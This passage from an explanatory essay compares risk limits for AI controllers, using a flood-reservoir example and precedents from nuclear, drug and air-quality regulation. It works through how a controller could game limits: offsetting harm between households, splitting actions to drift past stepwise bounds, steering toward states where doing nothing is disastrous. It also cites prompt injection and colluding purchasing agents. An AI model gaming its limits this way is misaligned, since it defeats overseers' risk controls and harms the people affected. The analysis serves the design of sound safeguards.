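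A limit on the newly harmed share, H, doesn't reliably prevent this offsetting. The 70 autumn floods could hit the 60 households that the controller saved in spring and ten others. Those 60 would have flooded that year under no-op, so only the other ten count towards H. H would be 0.01, and the controller would meet a limit of 0.01.

### Drift under a stepwise baseline

A stepwise baseline stops an agent from using an earlier reduction in risk to justify a large increase all at once. After the prevention in spring, the baseline for the next action is doing nothing from then on, which now gives a probability of 0.04. With a difference bound of 0.001 per step, the next action may raise that probability to at most 0.041.

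The weakness is that each step can use a new allowance. Let v be the probability that the house floods by the end of the year if the controller does nothing from the present moment on. At the start of the year, v equals p_0. At the end, it is one if the house has flooded and zero if it hasn't. The weather changes v from day to day, but if the controller does nothing, the expected change is zero. Let d be the expected change caused by one action. Adding the changes over the year gives:

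p_π − p_0 = expected total of all the d's

If every d is at most ε, the controller can raise the probability of flooding by up to ε times the number of steps. With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, the middle valley's probability can rise by 0.05, from 0.10 to 0.15. Under a stepwise ratio bound, the factors multiply. With ρ = 1.01, they reach 1.01^50, or about 1.64, so the probability can rise to about 0.164. The bound α^T on policies that stay close to a base policy compounds in the same way.

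The next table gives the highest permitted probability of flooding in the middle valley. "Prevention" means the reduction from 0.10 to 0.04.

| Limit | One step after prevention | 50 steps after prevention | After 50 steps without prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bound, 0.01 for the whole run | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ratio bound, 1.1 for the whole run | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Difference bound, 0.001 per step | 0.041 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
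| Ratio bound, 1.01 per step | 0.0404 | 0.066 | 0.164 |
| Absolute cap, 0.01 for the whole run | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A single cap on the whole run prevents drift, because every step counts against the same total. It also leaves little room to offset new harm with harm already prevented. Under a cap of ten, a controller that reduces the number of flooded households to four may flood at most six more. In the middle valley, though, the controller has to prevent 90 floods before it complies with the cap.

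Stepwise limits also depend on how often the controller acts. With one decision a day, the stepwise ratio bound rules out nothing in the middle valley after 232 days. With one decision an hour, the stepwise difference bound allows a total increase of 8.76 over the year, although a probability can't rise by more than 1. A controller can also meet the limit of 0.001 by splitting a gate movement that adds 0.01 into ten that each add 0.001.

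To limit the total increase to 0.01 over a year of daily decisions, the designer would need an ε of about 0.000027. Such a small allowance can block sensible plans. Suppose the controller wants to open a gate for one day before a storm and close it that evening. A stepwise comparison normally assumes that the controller does nothing after its next action, so it treats the gate as open for the rest of the year. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. They suggest assuming instead that the agent continues with its own policy. The designer would then have to make sure the controller actually closed the gate.

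Repeated small steps can also lead to a state in which doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would cause a crash, so a stepwise penalty wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. At the dam, a controller could gradually bring the reservoir to a level where doing nothing would flood 900 households, and a release that floods 800 would then count as an improvement.

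Resetting the baseline at every step might also make the agent's preferences change over time, so that it would give something up now to restrict its own later choices. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traced this problem to penalties that include an optimisation over the agent's possible policies, not to the resets. The probability v doesn't involve such an optimisation, since it assumes a fixed policy of doing nothing.

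### A running budget for one system

A designer can keep the stepwise comparison and prevent drift by deducting every increase in risk from a single budget. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes this for AI agents that make payments, send emails or change databases. Before each action, the software estimates how much more risk it carries than a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it, and deducts that amount from the budget. The contract fixes the defaults in advance, so an operator can't later choose one that makes an action look less risky. If the amount exceeds the remaining budget, the software blocks the action, replaces it with the default or asks a person to approve it.

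Actions that reduce risk don't add to the budget, so the agent can't use them to offset later increases. Chen proves that if no estimate is below the true charge, the true charges never total more than the starting budget. For the reservoir, the charge could be d whenever d is positive. A budget of 0.01 would then enforce the difference bound for the whole year, and a controller that added 0.001 at each step would use it up in ten steps. With a ratio bound, the designer would multiply the factors instead, and a controller with a factor of 1.01 at each step could take only nine steps without exceeding 1.1.

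Chen makes the charge depend on total exposure so far, such as the total money at risk. The charge for each action is the difference between the charge for the new total and the charge for the old one. Ten small actions are therefore charged the same as one large action that leads to the same total, so splitting an action doesn't reduce the charge. This works only if the risk depends on the total and not on the order of the actions, and only within one account. An operator might still avoid charges by starting a new session or acting through another company.

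Chen claims only a guarantee about the accounts, and points out that charging for risk could simply make an agent refuse to act or shift harm elsewhere. The companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), tests the approach in four simulated environments but doesn't present it as the standard benchmark for agent risk.

Giving no credit for reducing risk also removes the controller's reason to close the gate. If opening the gate adds 0.001 and closing it that evening removes the same amount, the full 0.001 still counts against the controller's budget. After ten such days the controller has used its whole budget, although it may have added no lasting risk.

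A designer could instead let reductions cancel earlier increases, but never allow the balance to fall below zero:

new balance = max(0, old balance + d)

The controller would have to keep this balance at or below ε. Closing a gate would then cancel the increase from opening it, but preventing other floods would not let the controller cause more later. After reducing the probability from 0.10 to 0.04, a controller with ε = 0.01 could raise it to only 0.05. The total increase over the year would also stay within ε, so there would be no drift. But the rule forbids some overall improvements. A controller that prevented 60 floods and later caused 20 would break it, even though 40 fewer households would flood than under no-op.

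### Many systems, each within its limit

The same accumulation can happen across systems. Suppose 20 dams affect the valley, each with its own controller. A natural way to judge one controller is to compare the valley as it is with how it would be if that controller did nothing and the other 19 kept running. If each controller adds 0.01 to the probability of flooding and the effects add up, every controller meets the difference bound, but the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30.

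With a ratio bound, the total permitted increase depends on when the operators install the dams. If the baseline for each new controller includes those already running, the permitted increases compound. Twenty successive increases of 10% raise the probability from 0.10 to about 0.67.

The comparison can also miss harm entirely. Suppose two dams each release enough water to flood the whole valley. If only one controller did nothing, the other would still flood it, so each has a harm difference of zero and a ratio of one. If both did nothing, 100 households would flood instead of 1,000.

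Comparing the valley as it is with a valley where no controller acts would reveal this. But if the designer applied that comparison to each controller separately, a third controller that never moved its gates would also fail, because harm from the other two would count against it. A relative limit would then lose one of its main advantages, that doing nothing always complies.

Small risks also add up across actions, as *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues for irreversible losses caused by AI systems.

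Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated this problem with a fleet of 50 AI purchasing agents. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 on an order, and the company was willing to risk $250,000 over a trading day. The company could recover, on average, three-quarters of an order's value. A price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once.

Every purchase passed its own check, yet the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs, with purchases totalling 2.4 times the limit on average. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the limit, but the total reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The total grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents, because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the company's limit fixed as the fleet grew. The simulation therefore shows the effect of adding up individual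 purchases more than any surprising interaction between agents.

### A shared budget and its difficulties

The remedy is to give all the systems one shared budget. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's version, a trusted program outside the agents charges each purchase to a common account and refuses any that would overdraw it. To be cautious, it charges 52% of each order's value, because 95% of orders would lose no more than that. With this budget, the fleet stayed within the limit in all 300 runs and put about half the permitted amount at risk. Doing nothing puts nothing at risk, so this limit is both an absolute cap and a difference bound.

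Stopping the fleet only after losses occurred worked less well. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit with a circuit breaker that detected them instantly, and 2.2 times the limit with one that detected them 50 time steps late.

The results depend heavily on the charges. With charges at half the correct level, the fleet exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. With charges at four times the correct level, it could make only 5% of its proposed purchases by value. When colluding agents could pass off final payments as refundable, the fleet exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

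A limit can also fail when losses rise together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a price alert that also reduced the recoverable share of each order from 75% to 25%. The account still appeared to be within its limit, but the true losses exceeded it in 59% of runs. Raising the charges helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps in a burst of 50, the fleet still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten made detection useless.

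Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public sets of agent tests to check whether agents respond together. In one set, a single malicious instruction planted in a shared resource led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action. In the reservoir example, a storm could similarly lead every controller in the valley to take the same action.

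A budget of probabilities avoids part of this problem. If each dam can flood a house by itself, the chance that at least one does so is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if all the floods come in the same storm. The sum can be too low when dams interact. Two releases may each be harmless alone but flood the house together, so testing each without the other would count zero risk against the budget.

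One solution is to add the controllers to the model in a fixed order and assign each one the increase in flood probability when it joins. These shares add up exactly to the difference in flood probability between having all the controllers and having none, but each share depends on the order. For the two dams that can each flood the whole valley, the first one added would be assigned 0.90 and the second 0. Averaging over both orders, a method known as the Shapley value, would assign 0.45 to each. With 20 dams, an exact calculation would require flood probabilities for about a million combinations of working and idle controllers.

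Someone also has to divide the budget among the dams. *CENTRY* (2026) addresses a similar problem within a single AI system by splitting the system's permitted risk among datasets, hardware and models. If twenty dams split a 0.01 budget equally, each would get 0.0005, and any share a dam didn't need would go unused. It is also hard to check whether a dam stays within such a small share. By the formula used for the safest valley, detecting an increase of 0.0005 in the middle valley takes about 5.7 million simulated years for each policy, compared with about 14,700 for an increase of 0.01.

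If the controllers draw on a common account instead, one can use up the budget before the others need it. In the purchasing simulation, the account allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those in the burst. After the budget ran out, even routine purchases had to wait for a refill. Giving each group of agents its own smaller budget within the total reduced this problem. When one group misbehaved, an innocent group could carry out 89% of its work instead of 48%.

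At a dam, a refusal may itself be dangerous, because a controller that can't open the gates may have no way to prevent an overflow. The designer could exempt actions that reduce total risk, since they don't need any of the budget.

Refilling the budget can bring drift back. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a running limit on a military AI agent's irreversible effects, with an operational commander setting the budget and deciding when to refill it. If the reservoir's operators approved a new budget of 0.01 every month, the controllers could add 0.12 over the year. In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's tests, attackers spread their transfers over three budget periods, and the account let through 72% of the campaign because it reset each period.

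Finally, the controllers need an up-to-date record of the shared budget. If 0.01 remains and two dams each use it, they add 0.02. To prevent this, the controllers must coordinate before any action that might exceed the budget, but coordination could fail if a storm cuts communications. Each dam could hold a small reserve for such emergencies, as long as all the reserves together fit within the shared budget.

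## Which combined limits repair the faults, and which are already in use?

The simple limits fail under different conditions, so a designer can try to repair the faults of one by combining it with another. If a policy has to satisfy both limits, the lower ceiling applies, and if satisfying either is enough, the higher one applies. The designer can also add a fixed allowance to a ceiling that depends on the baseline.

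### A relative limit and a cap together

Requiring both the difference bound and the absolute cap gives:

p_π ≤ min(δ, p_0 + ε)

With the example values, adding the difference bound to the cap changes nothing, because δ and ε are both 0.01 and p_0 + ε is never below δ. The difference bound is stricter than the cap only when p_0 is below δ − ε, which requires ε to be smaller than δ. With ε = 0.001, it sets the ceiling at baselines below 0.009. In the safest valley, the ceiling is then 0.0011, which is still 11 times the baseline but allows only about one flooded household a year, compared with ten under the cap alone. Combining the cap with the ratio bound instead lowers that valley's ceiling to 0.00011, but again forbids any harm when p_0 is zero.

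The cap also limits drift. Suppose operators install controllers one after another in the safest valley, each time counting the existing controllers as part of the baseline. A difference bound of 0.001 alone lets every new controller add another 0.001. With a cap of 0.01 as well, the first nine controllers can each add 0.001, which brings the probability to 0.0091, and the tenth can add only 0.0009.

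Where the baseline is above δ, the cap still creates a duty to rescue, which may be impossible to meet.

### A cap that gives way to the baseline

A designer can remove that duty by using whichever is higher, the cap or the baseline:

p_π ≤ max(δ, p_0)

Doing nothing always complies with this limit, which is the same as the cap at baselines up to δ and a difference bound with ε = 0 above that. In the most dangerous valley, a controller may leave an expected 900 households to flood but may not raise that number to 901. As under the difference bound, the controller has no reason to lock out operators who might switch it off.

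The limit still permits a hundredfold increase in the safest valley. In the middle valley, it permits a controller to flood 100 households instead of 100 others, or to prevent 60 floods in spring and cause 60 more in autumn.

A ceiling exactly at the baseline is also hard to test. If the designer requires the whole confidence interval for p_π − p_0 to lie at or below zero, a controller exactly as safe as no-op will almost always fail, however many years she simulates. To pass reliably, the controller has to reduce harm below the baseline. Detecting a reduction from 0.10 to 0.09 takes about 13,500 runs of each policy, by the formula used for the safest valley.

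### A ratio with a small addition

The ratio bound's ban at a baseline of zero disappears if the designer adds a constant to its ceiling:

p_π ≤ ρ·p_0 + δ

Here δ is added to the ceiling rather than capping the total. When p_0 is zero, the limit allows a probability of harm up to δ, so a controller can open a gate even though it can't rule out sweeping someone off the riverbed.

Protection in the safest valley depends heavily on the size of the addition, δ. With δ = 0.01, the ceiling there is 0.01011, about 101 times the baseline, so the protection that the ratio bound gave is lost. With δ = 0.0001, the ceiling is 0.00021, about twice the baseline. Even this small addition makes testing much easier, because detecting a rise from 0.0001 to 0.00021 takes about 201,000 runs of each policy, compared with 16.5 million for the ratio bound alone.

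Adding δ makes the ratio bound slightly looser at high baselines, where it is already too loose. With ρ = 1.1 and δ = 0.01, the ceiling reaches 1 at a baseline of 0.90, so the limit rules out nothing in the most dangerous valley.

### Differential privacy

Statisticians use this form in differential privacy, a standard for publishing facts about a group without revealing much about any one member. Software adds random noise to the figures before releasing them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used the method successfully.

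The guarantee compares two databases that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data. Leaving her data out corresponds to doing nothing. For every possible outcome of the publication:

probability with her data ≤ e^ε × probability without her data + δ

In this formula, ε sets the multiplier, e^ε, which corresponds to ρ, and is not the allowance in the difference bound. Suppose that if her data were left out, there would be a 0.10 chance that an insurer would refuse to cover her after reading the published figures. With ε = 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.105, so if δ is one in a million, including her data can raise the chance of refusal to at most about 0.1105.

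The original "pure" version of differential privacy has no δ. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes it as the strongest protection but says it may overestimate the risk to individuals, even when the attacker is extremely powerful. Researchers added δ for this reason.

Normal-curve noise shows how the overestimate can arise. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with a disease, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Including one more patient raises the true count by one. Most published figures are almost equally likely with or without her data, but the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit for figures far above the true count. No value of ε bounds this ratio for every figure, so the noise fails the pure version whatever ε is chosen. With ε = 0.5, which allows a ratio of about 1.65, the ratio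 is too high for figures more than 50.5 above the count without her. If her data are included, such a figure appears about once in 2.7 million publications, so a δ of about 1 in 2.7 million is enough to allow for it.

The addition can't replace the multiplier either. If the multiplier were one, each person's data could change the probability of an outcome by at most δ, and the data of a million people could together change it by at most a million times δ. With δ at one in 100 million, removing everybody's data would change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.01, so readers would learn almost nothing from the published figures. With δ at one in a million, the figures could be informative, but the limit would also allow a program that had a one-in-a-million chance of publishing each person's complete record. Such a program would have about a 63% chance of exposing at least one person.

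A multiplier avoids this dilemma because small factors compound across people. With ε = 0.01, one person's data can change a probability by about 1%, while the data of 1,000 people can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000. The published figures can so depend heavily on the group but very little on any one member. The added term, δ, then has to cover only rare exceptions and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

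Like other relative limits, the differential privacy guarantee doesn't prevent harm that would have happened anyway. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium whether or not her data were in the study. NIST notes that a vendor might promise that nobody can be re-identified from a database. To help organisations assess such claims, it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), which also describes common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice.

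### Limiting the ratios for harm and for escape

Differential privacy doesn't become vacuous at high baselines, because its guarantee covers every outcome, including escaping harm, and also holds with the two databases swapped. Applied to the reservoir, that gives a second condition:

1 − p_0 ≤ e^ε·(1 − p_π) + δ

Without the δ, this is a survival-ratio bound. A designer can borrow the idea by requiring both kinds of ratio limit:

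p_π ≤ ρ·p_0 + δ

1 − p_π ≥ (1 − η)(1 − p_0)

With ρ = 1.1, δ = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the ceilings are 0.00021 in the safest valley, 0.109 in the middle one and 0.901 in the most dangerous. The first condition sets the ceiling at low baselines and the second at high ones. Doing nothing always meets both conditions. Because both are linear inequalities, Gerlach and colleagues' software can search for a policy that meets both.

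A designer shouldn't copy the whole privacy guarantee, because it also limits reductions in harm. With ε = 0.1, a controller in the middle valley would have to let about 90 households flood, even if it could save them all.

The pair still lets reduced harm to some people offset added harm to others, and it still permits harm that would have happened anyway. It never requires a rescue, so it gives the most dangerous valley little protection beyond preventing the controller from making things much worse.

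### The survival-ratio bound with a cap

A designer who wants a fixed ceiling as well can combine the survival-ratio bound with an absolute cap:

p_π ≤ min(δ, p_0 + η(1 − p_0))

Combining the survival-ratio bound with a cap is nearly the same as combining the difference bound with a cap. If η is at least δ, the cap always sets the ceiling. With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the ceiling falls to 0.0011 in the safest valley, but the cap still sets it in the other two. The survival-ratio bound's main advantage is its strictness at high baselines, but it has no effect there because the cap is much stricter.

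The combination is more useful if a policy can comply by meeting either limit:

p_π ≤ max(δ, p_0 + η(1 − p_0))

With η = 0.001, the ceilings are 0.01, 0.1009 and 0.9001. This is the cap that gives way to the baseline, plus a small margin. The margin lets a controller that slightly increases harm comply, but it is too narrow to make testing easier, since detecting a rise from 0.90 to 0.9001 takes about 141 million runs of each policy. With η = 0.01, the test takes about 1.4 million runs of each, but the survival-ratio bound's ceiling is never below the cap, so the cap has no effect.

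### Adding a limit on the newly harmed share

Of these combinations, only those that keep a strict cap prevent large transfers of harm from some people to others. A separate limit on the share of people newly harmed, such as H ≤ 0.01, also prevents them.

Some combinations with H are redundant. Since p_π − p_0 can't exceed H, H ≤ 0.01 implies a difference bound of 0.01. Since H can't exceed p_π, a cap of 0.01 on p_π implies H ≤ 0.01.

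Limiting H adds more to the ratio bound than to max(δ, p_0). In the most dangerous valley, adding H ≤ 0.01 to the ratio bound lowers the highest allowed probability of harm from 0.99 to 0.91. Adding the same limit to max(δ, p_0) leaves the ceilings unchanged but rules out large transfers of harm from some households to others. A controller in the middle valley could then newly flood at most ten households, and only if it rescued at least ten others.

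A limit on H still doesn't count floods that the controller only brings forward. H also can't be calculated exactly from flood records, so a designer may have to use separate limits for each branch or household instead.

### All the ceilings compared

The table uses δ = ε = η = 0.01 and ρ = 1.1 unless a row gives another value. Each figure is the highest p_π that the limit allows.

| Limit | p_0 = 0.0001 | p_0 = 0.10 | p_0 = 0.90 |
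|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Difference bound | 0.0101 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Ratio bound | 0.00011 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Survival-ratio bound | 0.0101 | 0.109 | 0.901 |
| Difference bound (ε = 0.001) and cap | 0.0011 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ratio bound and cap | 0.00011 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| max(δ, p_0) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| ρ·p_0 + δ | 0.01011 | 0.12 | 1 |
| ρ·p_0 + δ, with δ = 0.0001 | 0.00021 | 0.1101 | 0.9901 |
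| ρ·p_0 + δ (δ = 0.0001) and survival-ratio bound | 0.00021 | 0.109 | 0.901 |
| Survival-ratio bound (η = 0.001) and cap | 0.0011 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Survival-ratio bound (η = 0.001) or cap | 0.01 | 0.1009 | 0.9001 |
| Ratio bound and H ≤ 0.01 | 0.00011 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| max(δ, p_0) and H ≤ 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

### Nuclear power: from a ratio to fixed numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a ratio to background risk since 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, gives the two objectives. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from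 all other causes.

If p_0 is the risk without the plant and the plant's risk adds to it, each objective is a ratio bound with ρ = 1.001. The NRC chose 0.1% because it considered that increase low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern. It added that a larger increase would not necessarily be significant. The objectives are goals and don't replace the NRC's binding regulations.

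The baseline has never been close to zero, because people everywhere die in accidents and of cancer, and in practice it hasn't varied much. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 uses fixed limits of 5 in 10 million a year for prompt deaths and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancers. These are a thousandth of background risks of 5 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000. Because the limits are the same for every town, the ratio has become a difference bound. With a local baseline, a town with half the usual accident rate would get half the allowance for prompt deaths.

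The health objectives were also hard to use in decisions about individual plants. In 1996, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said that relying on them alone was impractical for routine use. The NRC instead adopted guidelines for two events inside the plant. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 years. These guidelines are absolute caps. A ratio limit would ban reactors altogether, because neither event can happen without one.

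Some existing plants were above these guidelines. In its 1997 draft guide on changes to licensed plants, the NRC staff expected such plants to propose only changes that reduced the risk or left it the same. That is close to max(δ, p_0), where doing nothing means leaving the plant unchanged. A plant with a core damage frequency of 2 in 10,000 a year didn't have to improve under the draft guide, but it couldn't propose a change that raised the risk.

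The NRC handles improvements to existing plants separately. It can order a change beyond what adequate protection requires if the change would substantially improve safety and the improvement justifies the cost. The Advisory Committee had proposed something similar in 1980. Its trial scheme gave each risk a lower goal and an upper limit, above which a plant was unacceptable. It also required further reductions if they cost less than a threshold, tentatively set at $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted. Such a cost test creates a duty to reduce harm without requiring a plant to meet a cap at any price.

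The 1986 policy was unchanged as of August 2025, but the NRC has since finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) described the proposed requirement for a comprehensive measure of risk as a departure from earlier practice. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March that the final version had changed a proposal about health objectives. The relevant requirement in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, calls for risk measures and objectives "acceptable to" the NRC and doesn't mention the 0.1% ratio. Applicants propose the measures and objectives themselves, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*.

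In July 2026, the NRC also proposed removing the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation protection rules. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported that the specific exposure limits would stay the same. The proposal would keep the absolute caps but drop the wording on further reductions below them.

### Diabetes drugs: a ratio that needs enough events

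In 2007, a combined analysis of trials suggested that the diabetes drug Avandia might increase the risk of heart attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in 2008 with guidance for all new drugs that lower blood sugar. According to questions the FDA later put to its advisers, the guidance recommended that a company show before approval that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the cardiovascular risk ratio was below 1.8. A stricter standard, usually tested in a larger trial after approval, required the upper end to be below 1.3.

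This ratio bound includes a standard of evidence. A small trial gives a wide interval, so it fails even if the drug is harmless. The Meta rule that Alcain and colleagues criticised was instead most permissive when there was least data.

The number of events required depends on the ratio that the company has to rule out. If the drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk and the two groups are the same size, a trial with a 90% chance of success needs approximately:

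events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln ρ)²

Trials need about 122 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths to test a limit of 1.8, and 611 to test a limit of 1.3. Observing 611 events takes about 61,000 patient-years among patients with a 1% annual risk of such an event, and about 15,000 among patients with a 4% risk. The FDA therefore recommended including patients at higher cardiovascular risk so that trials would have enough events for a meaningful estimate.

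The same ratio allows more extra harm among high-risk patients. A drug that just met the limit of 1.3 could cause three extra events a year per 1,000 patients with a 1% baseline risk, and 12 per 1,000 with a 4% baseline risk. A ratio measured in high-risk patients applies to low-risk patients only if it stays constant as the baseline changes, and Huitfeldt and colleagues doubt that it does for harmful effects.

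*FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) reports that, by March 2020, none of the cardiovascular trials that followed the guidance had identified an increased risk. The new drugs may have been safe anyway, or companies may have dropped risky ones before these trials.

That month, the FDA published new draft guidance that covers safety more broadly and, according to its Federal Register notice, FDA (2020), replaces the 2008 guidance. AJMC's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on T2D Medication Safety Trials* reports that the FDA no longer recommends that every company "uniformly rule out a specific degree of risk" for these cardiovascular events. In May 2026, the FDA's page for *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) still described the new guidance as a draft and "not for implementation". The FDA therefore no longer recommends the fixed ratio limits, but no final guidance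 has replaced them.

### Air quality: an increment, a standard and offsets

US air-quality law combines a difference bound with an absolute cap. National standards set the highest acceptable concentration of each major pollutant. Areas with cleaner air also have an "increment" for some pollutants, which EPA (2007) defines as the most by which the concentration may rise above a legally defined baseline. The ceiling in a clean area is therefore:

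min(national standard, baseline + increment)

For nitrogen dioxide averaged over a year, the standard is about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, and the increment in most clean areas is 25. Where the baseline is 20, the concentration may rise to 45. Without the increment, it could rise to five times the baseline and still meet the standard. Where the baseline is 90, the concentration may rise only to 100, because the full increment would exceed the standard. National parks and similar areas with special protection have an increment of only 2.5.

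The law also limits drift from one factory to the next. The baseline is generally the air quality when the first large source in an area applies for a permit, although construction at large sources counts from a fixed earlier date. Later applicants share what remains of the same increment instead of each getting a new one. Like a shared budget for several dams, this has the disadvantage that early applicants can use most of the increment.

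Regulators also can't observe the baseline once new sources are running. The EPA has therefore tracked the use of increments mainly by calculating the effect of emissions rather than by monitoring the air, and in 2007 it proposed changes to the calculation. EPA (2010) extended the system to fine particles. If a change to a state's plan would worsen the air relative to a baseline, the current rule, eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, still requires the state to show that the change won't cause an increment to be exceeded.

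Where pollution already exceeds the standard, a simple cap would prohibit every new source, however small, but the law allows a large new source under strict conditions. A federal ruling in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies where a state doesn't have adequate rules of its own. It requires the source to control its emissions as far as possible and to obtain "more than equivalent" reductions from existing sources. There must also be progress towards the standard. The copy published by J. J. Keller still had this wording in September 2026.

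If a new factory would emit 100 tonnes a year and existing factories cut their emissions by 110, total emissions fall by 10 tonnes a year. A rule that requires this is stricter than max(δ, p_0), which would let the total stay the same. The rule still doesn't require the new factory to bring the whole area within the standard, because the state is responsible for doing that through its plan.

The offsets are deliberate, and they have the same weakness as offsetting in the valley. People living beside the new factory may breathe dirtier air, while people near the factories that cut their emissions get the benefits.
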